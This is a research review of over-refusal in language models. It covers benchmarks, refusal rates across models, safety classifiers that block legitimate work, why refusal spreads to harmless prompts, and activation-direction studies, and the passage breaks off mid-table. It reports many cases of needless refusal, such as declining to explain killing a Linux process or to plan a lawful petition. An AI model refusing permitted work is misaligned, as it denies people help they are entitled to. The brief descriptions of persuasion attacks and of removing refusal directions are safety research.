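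Partial refusals are harder to classify, and how researchers count them can greatly change the measured over-refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, complied with 87.5 percent of the FalseReject test prompts, which suggests an over-refusal rate of about 12 percent. They then scored the responses again with a separate category for answers that avoid harmful content but still engage with the request. When they counted those answers as useful, the success rate rose to 99.7 percent, which implies an over-refusal rate of 0.3 percent.

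*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates responses on a five-level scale. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 3 is a plain refusal with little explanation, and level 5 is a response that scolds the user, rejects even safe related requests or ends the conversation. Level 2 covers both vague answers that omit key details and refusals that offer a useful alternative, so two responses at this level could differ widely in how much they help the user.

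Some answers contain no refusal but still leave out what the user asked for. A judge that only rewards the model for not refusing could give these answers full marks. In the same paper, the reward for training on harmless prompts is therefore the average of two scores, one from such a judge and one from a second model that rates how helpful the answer is.

Researchers can also disagree about which prompts are harmless. The FalseReject annotators kept prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context, so the test counts some refusals as errors even when the harm of the request depends on who is asking and why. Other prompts contain no question or request. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a message in which someone says they are proud to be Jewish. Llama 3 8B replied that it could not produce anything discriminatory, which is plainly wrong.

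An average refusal rate can hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people.

The arithmetic behind published over-refusal rates also needs checking. Al Hasan and Biswas report a rate of 4.22 percent for Llama 3 8B on XSTest, but no whole number of refusals out of the 250 harmless prompts gives that figure. It matches 19 refusals out of 450, the total number of harmless and harmful prompts. If they divided by 450, the rate on the harmless prompts alone would be 7.6 percent.

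The decoding method matters too. Al Hasan and Biswas used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so can hide other likely responses. For example, Qi and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. It began its refusal with "I", which had a probability of 61 percent. "As" had 21 percent and "It" 16 percent, and either could begin a refusal or an answer.

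### How over-refusal grows with the number of refusals

Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of refusal training directly in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They fine-tuned early LLaMA models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. Adding a few hundred of these safety examples, about 3 percent of the data, made the models much safer without significantly reducing their general abilities. But with 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the data, the model refused more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

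All the added refusals followed harmful prompts, so the over-refusal must have come from generalization. The models were small, and XSTest deliberately uses prompts that look harmful, so the result does not mean the model refused half of ordinary requests.

Later work suggests that the number of refusals matters less than the examples that accompany them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with proper answers, and substantially reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe. Sam and colleagues' models did not turn down more ordinary requests when their pretraining data included more refusals. Reflection's results for Beam show that a small amount of refusal data does not guarantee a low rate of over-refusal. None of this work repeats Bianchi and colleagues' experiment on a large modern model, so the amount that causes over-refusal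 today could be quite different.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.03). This suggests that greater safety does not always come with more over-refusal. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
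|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen 2.5 did well on both measures, and Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both. But with only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. A comparison across models also can't rule out a trade-off within a single model. Adding refusals to Qwen's training might still make it refuse more harmless prompts, as it did when Bianchi and colleagues tried this with LLaMA.

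### Refusal rates in 2026

The lowest recent over-refusal rates come from a developer's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often several models refused harmless requests in seven languages and 16 sensitive areas, such as illegal drugs and violent extremism. Anthropic ran the test once through its API and once with the system prompt from its chat product, which is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's message.

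| Model | Refusals without a system prompt | Refusals with the chat product's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also describes needless refusals as rare.

Older figures are much higher. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, refused 38 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts outright with its original system prompt. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts.

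The figures of 38 percent and less than 1 percent come from tests that differ in almost every respect, so they don't establish that over-refusal fell by that much. Anthropic uses clearly harmless requests rather than prompts that researchers picked because models refused them, and it counts only responses that decline to engage. Its prompts are private, which makes leakage less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

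Comparisons on the same test show no clear trend over time. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, Qi and colleagues measured refusal rates of 67 percent for Llama 3 8B and 79 percent for Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, but 31 percent for Qwen3 8B, from 2025. These models come from different companies, so the lower rate may reflect choices made by Alibaba, Qwen3's developer, more than the passage of time. Among Meta's models, Al Hasan and Biswas found that the refusal rate on ToxiGen rose slightly, from 6.6 percent for Llama 2 7B to 8.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

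Progress in reducing over-refusal of text requests may not extend to spoken ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept spoken requests. Two recent models, Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-V2-Omni, refused 49 and 45 percent of its harmless queries.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots, Lambert (2026) says that needless refusals have become less prominent over the years because companies now refuse a narrower set of harms and try to be balanced on controversial subjects. Anthropic's results fit that account for straightforward questions, but they give little evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would handle prompts as awkward as those in FalseReject. Independent testers could find out by running the same prompts on old and new models.

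### Blocks by a separate classifier

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable to detect dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, but it switched them off for the tests above. When a harmless request triggers a classifier, the user may see what looks like a refusal even though the model didn't decline. Anthropic's refusal rates don't include these cases.

This made outside tests of Claude Fable 5 hard to interpret. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request sent through the API produced a refusal unless the tester chose to retry it on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 took over, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Testers had to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole product, including blocks and replacement answers.

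Anthropic expected some false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes the company as calling the safeguards "deliberately more conservative" at launch in June, and says they could affect legitimate scientific and security work. Two months later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. According to the September system card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

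Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Because the models in each pair share weights, training data can't explain any difference between them. On Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks.

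The 5.1 points measure lost score, which differs from the refusal rate because blocking a task the model would have failed anyway doesn't lower its score. Still, they suggest that in technical work, the classifiers around a model can now needlessly block more work than the model's own refusals do.

### Training data or system prompt?

Lambert recalls two notorious refusals from 2023. When a user asked Llama 2 how to kill a Linux process, it replied that harming processes "or any other living being" was unethical. Claude 2.1 apologised and declined a similar question about Python. Lambert argues that both refusals resulted from training and from how the companies deployed the models, including their system prompts. Lambert adds that modern chat products also use separate filters.

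A separate filter probably didn't produce Llama 2's reply. Filters usually return a fixed message, but this reply discussed the ethics of processes at length and then recommended several useful tools, including the `kill` command. Llama 2 must have written it, whatever instructions it had received.

System prompts affect how often models over-refuse. Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless XSTest prompts when Röttger and colleagues removed its system prompt, though it still refused some. In Anthropic's tests, removing the system prompt eliminated all of Fable 5.1's needless refusals and about three fifths of Sonnet 5's. But the same prompt also raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.7 to 99.5 percent.

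The same instruction can affect models differently. A prompt-only method that Qi and colleagues compared with others raised Llama 3's refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from 67 to 93 percent but lowered Gemma 2's from 79 to 75 percent. *AOR-Bench* found that asking audio models to scrutinise requests more closely made some refuse more, while others changed little or refused less in certain categories. A system prompt can bring out a model's tendency to refuse, but training largely determines how strong that tendency is.

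In the book, Lambert also attributes the balance between safety and helpfulness to training methods and the developers' guidelines for choosing data, and says the accepted remedy for over-refusal is to change the training data. Over-refusal can be hard to remove from a model that has already been trained extensively, so Lambert says it is often better to start again from the pretrained model.

Al Hasan and Biswas likewise attribute over-refusal mainly to later training, because models from the same family had similar rates across sizes and generations. Their evidence is weak because the difference in over-refusal between families was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and models in a family also tend to share pretraining data. Models in a family may also share a default system prompt, since the researchers used each model's own chat format and some formats insert one automatically.

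We therefore can't tell from an over-refusal score whether a developer used refusal substitution. A model could refuse 10 percent of harmless prompts because a filter put refusals after harmless questions, because refusals spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones, because human raters preferred cautious answers, or because its system prompt included an instruction to be cautious. The responses give better clues. If a model often refuses in identical words, its training may well have included a canned refusal, though it could also have learned the sentence from another model's output. Refusal rates that rise and fall with the share of data the filter flagged would also point to substitution.

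To measure the effect of substitution, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the treatment of flagged examples, as Luo and colleagues did for abstention. The developer could then test both on new harmless prompts, first without a system prompt or an outside classifier, and then with each added.

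## Why refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Bianchi and colleagues used training data in which refusals followed only harmful prompts, but their model also learned to refuse harmless ones. It must have learned a rule that covered more than harmful prompts, and the training examples fit several such rules.

### Rules that fit the same examples

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors endorse a product as if they were genuine users. Only the deception is harmful, but a training example that pairs the whole request with a refusal can also teach a model to associate refusing with making a video, endorsing a product and asking for help.

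Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse this request and to comply with a request for a poem about the sea. At least three rules fit both examples, but they lead to different responses to new requests.

| Request | Refuse harmful intent | Refuse the word "testimonial" | Refuse help with advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake testimonial video (training) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Poem about the sea (training) | Answer | Answer | Answer |
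| Testimonial video with real customers | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Poster for a bake sale | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Restaurant reviews by invented diners | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |

A model that follows the rule about the word "testimonial" will refuse to help with an honest video but agree to write fake reviews. Adding more refusals to the data won't steer the model toward the right rule unless some of the new examples are requests that the rules would treat differently.

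Refusal substitution can make a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. If a filter has put refusals after innocent questions about contraception, the rule "refuse harmful intent" no longer fits the data, and a cruder rule based on the subject may fit better.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues use the term *refusal triggers* for harmless cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing. To isolate these triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and then rewrite the prompt, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. If GPT-4o declined to answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the process. For example, a prompt about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office became one about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely."

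GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewritten prompts at three levels. Level 1 keeps every event and object but may change the wording, Level 2 may drop one element, and Level 3 may drop any number. The Level 3 paraphrase omits the filing cabinet and is about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The researchers then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which other developers had modified so that it rarely refused. The table shows how often it refused the harmless prompts.

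| Prompts | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals can fit its data by refusing everything, and this one nearly did, so the last column is more informative. Rewording a request made almost no difference, but dropping parts of it reduced refusals considerably. The model therefore seems to have responded more to the request's content than to its exact phrasing. This evidence is limited, though, because Level 1 paraphrases can keep many of the important words, as the filing cabinet one does.

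Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. They compared its internal activity on ordinary requests with its activity on the rewritten prompts. Activity on requests the model refused resembled activity on their nearest rewritten prompts more closely than activity on requests it answered did. This correlation doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the refusals. The form of the refusals may also matter, since *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that stock refusal sentences become tied to superficial cues in harmful prompts.

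### Matched harmless examples

If harmless parts of harmful prompts trigger refusals, a developer can add those parts to the training data with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 rewritten prompts. They compared the result with the usual remedy of adding ordinary instructions, in this case about 22,000 examples from Alpaca.

| Test of the uncensored Llama 3 | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 Alpaca examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
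|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database programming requests refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success rate (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples, though about ninety times fewer, gave far better results on harmless requests. But they also made the model somewhat less safe, and it still refused general requests and OR-Bench prompts much more often than the original model did.

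Triggers alone don't easily explain the maths result. The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all the school maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with a request to rob a filing cabinet. A likelier explanation is that Alpaca's instructions differ from the harmful prompts in many ways besides harm, such as subject and style. A model could fit the data by answering whatever resembles Alpaca and refusing everything else, much as Xu and colleagues' chatbot may have changed the subject whenever a remark sounded like Reddit. Matched examples conflict with that rule because they are harmless but resemble the harmful prompts in almost every other way.

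The matching has to be close. When Xue and colleagues trained on Level 2 paraphrases instead, refusals of Koala requests rose from 21.1 to 54.6 percent, almost as high as with Alpaca. But the attack success rate also fell from 8.0 to 3.5 percent, so closer matches may make a model somewhat less safe.

The training method also matters. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of having the model imitate a set of refusals, and rewarded it according to a rule that checked its responses for harm. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98.5 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Matched examples reduced this to 57.1 percent. Refusing unrelated requests and refusing requests that resemble harmful ones may therefore be separate problems, and a low refusal rate on one doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

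These numbers are more useful for showing how refusal spreads than for estimating how much it spreads in practice. Few released models would refuse 96 percent of maths problems, and the experiments started from models with almost no refusals left. The experiments also relied on keyword matching, so a useless answer to a harmful request could count as a successful attack.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a related method that expands each harmful prompt into a pair, with a harmful paraphrase to refuse and a harmless request on the same topic to answer. These pairs mainly reduced false refusals of the harmless requests in new pairs. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the paper warns against treating the pairs as the proven cause.

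A few borderline examples also had a large effect in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024). The paper's method trains a model to break off a harmful answer at any point, by teaching it to predict "Sorry" after every token of the harmful answers in its training set. With Llama 3 70B, six attacks succeeded an average of 70.6 percent of the time after ordinary safety training, and 8.8 percent after this method. But the method also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 18.8 to 64.0 percent. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to about 63,000 other training examples reduced over-refusal to 18.0 percent, while attack success rose only to 13.2 percent.

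However, Yuan and colleagues measured the improvement on the rest of XSTest, whose prompts people wrote to the same design as the added ones. If all 200 added prompts were harmless, only 50 harmless prompts were left for the test, and the 18 percent refusal rate amounts to nine refusals. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such prompts could be from about 10 to 31 percent. That is still far below 64 percent, but the test doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of borderline prompts.

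### How one training step changes other prompts

When a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make a refusal more likely after one prompt, it also changes the model's response to other prompts, because they all depend on the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a formula from earlier work on learning dynamics to describe this effect for the first token of a response:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x')\;\approx\;-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

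The left side of the equation is the change in the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens after a prompt *x'* when the model takes one training step on prompt *x* and answer *y*. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. *G* describes how the loss on the training example changes with the score of each possible token, *K* determines how the correction for *x* changes the scores for *x'*, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

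Each entry of *K*, the neural tangent kernel, compares how a token's score after *x'* and a token's score after *x* depend on the model's weights. For each weight, the rates at which the two scores change with that weight are multiplied together, and the entry is the sum of these products. The sum is large when the two scores depend on the same weights in the same way. A correction to the response to *x* then changes the response to *x'* almost as much.

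A simplified version makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and let *p* be its probability of refusing the training prompt *x*. Let *k* be the similarity between *x* and another prompt, on a scale where every prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself. One training step then changes the log-odds of refusing the other prompt, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) if *q* is the probability of refusing it, by

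$$+\eta k(1-p)\ \text{ if the training answer is a refusal,}\qquad -\eta k p\ \text{ if it is a real answer.}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts out refusing every prompt 5 percent of the time, and that refusal training raises the log-odds of refusing one harmful prompt by 3. The model now refuses that prompt 51 percent of the time, a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.8 to it about 37 percent of the time, and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.2 about 9 percent of the time.

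The same calculation suggests why 248 matched examples could outweigh 22,000 ordinary ones. If the model refuses an ordinary training prompt with probability 0.01, training it to answer that prompt has little effect. If it refuses a matched prompt with probability 0.5, the correction is fifty times as large, and more of it carries over to similar harmless prompts. If the similarity is 0.2 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 for matched ones, the initial corrections add up to 44 units from the 22,000 ordinary examples and 99 from the 248 matched examples. But matched prompts also resemble the harmful ones, so training the model to answer them makes it somewhat less likely to refuse the harmful ones. This would explain the loss of safety in Xue and colleagues' results.

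*Discern Truth from Falsehood* supports the general account with measurements of the size of *K* for 25 harmful, 25 seemingly harmful and 25 ordinary prompts, taken while fine-tuning a model. The similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high from the start, and ordinary safety training barely changed it. Refusal probabilities also moved together for a harmful question about "terminating people I don't like" and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company.

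The size of *K* shows how strongly two prompts affect each other, but not whether refusal will go up or down. The simple account also doesn't predict that seemingly harmful prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another. Given that similarity, training on ordinary answers should do a fair amount to keep a model answering seemingly harmful prompts, but over-refusal still grew.

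### Separating the prompts before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reduces the similarity between harmful and harmless prompts inside the model before teaching it to refuse anything. This stage, called contrastive refinement, uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts, without any answers. It adjusts the model so that activity at an intermediate layer becomes more similar for prompts within each group and less similar between the groups. The layers after that one stay fixed. Ordinary safety training follows, with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples.

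The researchers compared this with ordinary safety training alone and with adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of 1,319 harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | XSTest prompts added to the data | Contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 53% | 71% |
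| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Contrastive refinement barely affected safety in the two larger models and raised the smallest model's share of safe responses from 72 to 81 percent. But it damaged some general abilities. Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45 to 39 percent, and a model acting as judge rated its answers better than those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46 percent of the time.

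The measured similarity between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage, as it should if the theory is correct. These measurements are better evidence than the paper's proof that separating the internal activity for the two kinds of prompts must reduce *K*, because one step of the proof drops a term that grows with the separation.

Adding XSTest prompts to the data helped much less here than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Even after training on those prompts, Llama 3 8B answered only 84 percent of the harmless ones, up from 79 percent. Yuan and colleagues' model was more than eight times larger and began with far more over-refusal, so it had more room to improve. Still, the difference suggests that 200 borderline examples may not fix every model.

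### Over-refusal without refusals in the data

An earlier experiment casts doubt on the idea that refusals in the training data cause over-refusal. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) trained models on harmful prompts with harmful answers, but reversed the usual objective to push the models away from those answers. They tried one penalty that lowered the probability of the harmful answer and another that also discouraged words with similar meanings. The rest of the data came from Alpaca.

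For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained another set of models on the same prompts with safe answers instead of harmful ones, which is essentially refusal substitution. They then tested all the models on XSTest at several stages of training. Early on, the penalised models rarely refused harmless prompts but were not very safe. As they became safer, they also refused more harmless prompts, and their results fell on the same curve as those of the models trained on safe answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the fine-tuning data do not cause over-refusal.

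The experiment rules out the claim that over-refusal requires refusal examples in the fine-tuning data. It does not show that such examples are harmless, because over-refusal can have more than one cause. The learning-dynamics account can explain both this result and that of Bianchi and colleagues, who found that adding refusals increased over-refusal. Whether a developer rewards a refusal or penalises a harmful answer, training makes the model less likely to comply with a harmful prompt, and this change carries over to similar prompts. Probability shifts from compliant answers to other responses, which can include apologies and refusals the model learned in pretraining.

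Deletion applies no such pressure, so a model trained with deletion alone should fall near the start of the curve reported by Lu and colleagues, with little over-refusal and little safety. Lu and colleagues did not train such a model, so their result is not evidence that substitution is better than deletion.

The training method can change the trade-off between safety and answering harmless prompts. Contrastive refinement produced models that answered more harmless prompts at nearly the same level of safety. Lu and colleagues had earlier suggested that the method has little effect on the trade-off, but this holds for the penalties and safe answers they compared, not for every method.

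Penalties had one advantage over substitution, which was that they left fewer harmful responses. When the researchers used only 100 harmful prompts, the original Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses to 518 test prompts after training with the meaning-based penalty, and 80 after training on safe answers. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the numbers were 0 and 14. A developer who has kept the flagged answers might therefore do better to penalize them than to replace them, though the penalty alone won't prevent over-refusal.

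Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal with harmless examples, but failed. They took toxic words from their harmful prompts, had a model write 3,335 harmless prompts containing those words, and added helpful answers. The resulting model was less safe than before, and when they increased the penalty to compensate, it sometimes replied in languages other than English. They suspect that the machine-written data degraded the model. The harmless prompts may also have had too little in common with the harmful ones, since a word like "kill" appears in questions about both murder and software. Xue and colleagues instead kept the whole situation and removed only the harm. They also trained their model on refusals to the harmful prompts, whereas a penalty pushes a model away from one answer without giving it another.

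### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could refuse a harmless prompt because it mistakes the prompt for a harmful one, or because something in the prompt triggers a refusal even though the model represents the prompt as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of the second error. They examined the models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input. Chat software adds formatting markers between these two points to show that the request has ended. Models often stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers left these markers out.

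At the end of the request, the model's internal activity clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model went on to respond wrongly. At the end of the whole input, a few tokens later, it clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model wrongly refused a harmless prompt, its activity therefore resembled that for other harmless prompts at the first position and that for refused prompts at the second. The error seems to arise after the model has recognized the prompt as harmless.

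Zhao and colleagues tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They calculated a direction in the models' internal activity for each. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean right angles. Adding either direction to the activity made models refuse harmless requests, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

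A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it. The authors replied that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making refusal-like words more probable. This limits what the cake example can prove, because "No" is both the correct answer and a refusal-like word. A request to make a bomb is more informative. When asked whether that request is harmful, the model normally answers "Certainly," but steering it towards refusal changed the answer to "No." A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

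*HARC* (2026) later reported the same separation in other models. The directions for harmfulness and refusal diverged in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the pattern recurred in five model families.

This seems to conflict with *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which attributes over-refusal to the similarity of harmful and seemingly harmful prompts. Its researchers also used an algorithm to sort XSTest prompts into two groups by the internal activity they produced. At the best layer, the groups matched the true labels for less than 76 percent of prompts, while labeling every prompt harmful would have matched 55 percent. But such an algorithm separates prompts by their largest differences, which may be in subject rather than harm. The researchers also calculated *K* at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that internal activity reflects refusal more than harm.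 Two prompts could be easy to distinguish at the end of the request and still affect each other strongly at the end of the input, a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the direction for harmfulness varies more between types of risk than the direction for refusal does. This could help refusal spread, because training a model to refuse requests about drugs would strengthen much the same response as training it to refuse requests about hacking.

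### Can a developer remove only the mistaken refusals?

If false refusals had their own direction in a model's internal activity, a developer could remove it and leave justified refusals alone. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. They obtained a direction for justified refusals by subtracting the model's average activity on ordinary prompts from its average on harmful ones. They obtained a direction for false refusals the same way, using harmless prompts that seem harmful in place of the harmful ones. They then removed each direction in turn from the model's activity.

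| What the researchers removed | Harmful requests answered | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Direction for justified refusals | 93.0% | 100% |
| Direction for false refusals | 46.1% | 100% |
| Direction for false refusals, without the part it shares with justified refusals | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Removing the whole direction for false refusals also made the model comply with nearly half of the harmful requests, so false refusals and refusals of harmful requests must overlap. When Wang and colleagues removed only the part that did not overlap, the model explained how to "kill the lights" in a room, a request it had previously called violent, but still refused to help crack passwords.

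But the model still refused about a third of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and the method worked less well on other models. The share of these prompts answered rose from 27.3 to 47.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 5.5 to 26.7 percent for Llama 2 13B. Some of the remaining refusals involve content that resembles harm. Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking after the full correction. With a weaker separation of the two directions, it warned that this could be harmful to the fish's health, and with an even weaker separation, it gave instructions.

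Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, reached a similar conclusion by studying what users ask a model to do with a text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, sometimes on texts with alarming content. One prompt was a request to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. The researchers count a refusal here as a mistake, though some developers might reasonably want a model to decline.

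Refusals of harmful instructions shared a single direction across tasks. The directions for over-refusals varied with the task, and their average overlapped only partly with the shared direction (cosine similarity of 0.41 at one of the later layers). The model's activity on a wrongly refused translation request resembled its activity on other translation requests, not on harmful instructions. Removing the shared direction reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of refusal at every layer, but Maskey and colleagues caution that it may have picked up differences in wording between the datasets.

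### What a model still knows after learning to refuse

These results suggest that fine-tuning on refusals mainly changes when a model refuses, not how it represents harm. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models' responses changed, but their internal representation of harm at the end of the request hardly did, and it remained good enough to use as a safety filter. A filter based on this representation identified 75 percent of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, identified 17.8 percent.

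In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for what remains after refusal training. They trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. Both models in each pair had the same safety training on 1,000 examples, but one was first trained on 1,000 harmful answers. Afterwards, both complied with almost no harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

The researchers then used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it most strongly suggests. At four points in each response, they listed the top 20 words and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, such as "credentials" in a request about unauthorised access. Models that had once trained on harmful answers had more such words on average at all three sizes. The gap was small, at most about 0.1 words out of 20, but the models' behaviour also differed. When Yang and colleagues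 trained both models on harmful answers again, the one with earlier exposure became unsafe more quickly.

Training on harmful answers and adding refusals later therefore differs from replacing the answers with refusals from the start. But a model may have learned the information in the flagged answers elsewhere in pretraining, and a canned refusal doesn't remove it.

Deletion and substitution could still have different effects on how well a model recognises harm, especially in pretraining. Li and colleagues found that models trained with some toxic text represented toxicity slightly more distinctly, and only substitution keeps the flagged prompts. Nobody has yet compared the internal representations of models trained with each method on the same flagged data. Zhao and colleagues' method would suit this comparison because it could show whether a model represents a prompt as harmless even when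 it wrongly refuses it. If so, matched examples may only have to correct the response. Otherwise, the developer also has to teach the model to distinguish those prompts from harmful ones.

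## Topic avoidance

A model can also avoid a whole topic, declining even the harmless questions within it. For example, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi, a Chinese model, for help organising a lawful petition. Kimi supplied a detailed plan when the request named a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when the same request was set in China.

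The activity was the same in both versions, so its harmfulness can't easily explain the difference. Ignorance can't either, because Kimi had shown that it could plan a petition. Rathi and Radford's filtered model is a better example of ignorance. It answered medical questions but attributed botulism to bullying. A developer can correct avoidance by adding proper answers to the training data, but an ignorant model has to learn the subject first.

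### Sensitive subjects and harmful text

Xu and colleagues built a separate filter for subjects they thought a chatbot should avoid: politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. They trained it on Reddit forums devoted to each subject and tested it on 1,811 examples from 131 conversations that they had pairs of people hold on these subjects. The topic filter recognised 88.5 percent of the examples about politics and 86.7 percent of those about religion, but only 32.1 percent of those about sex and relationships. Their safety filter, which detects offensive language, flagged 9.6 percent of all the examples, so most talk about sensitive subjects is not offensive, at least by that filter's standard.

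The researchers then ran the filters alongside their largest chatbot, which changed the subject whenever a filter flagged either speaker's words. People compared each version with the unfiltered chatbot and chose the one they would rather talk to.

| Filter running alongside the chatbot | Acceptable replies in adversarial dialogues | Changes of subject in ordinary chats | People who preferred it to the unfiltered chatbot |
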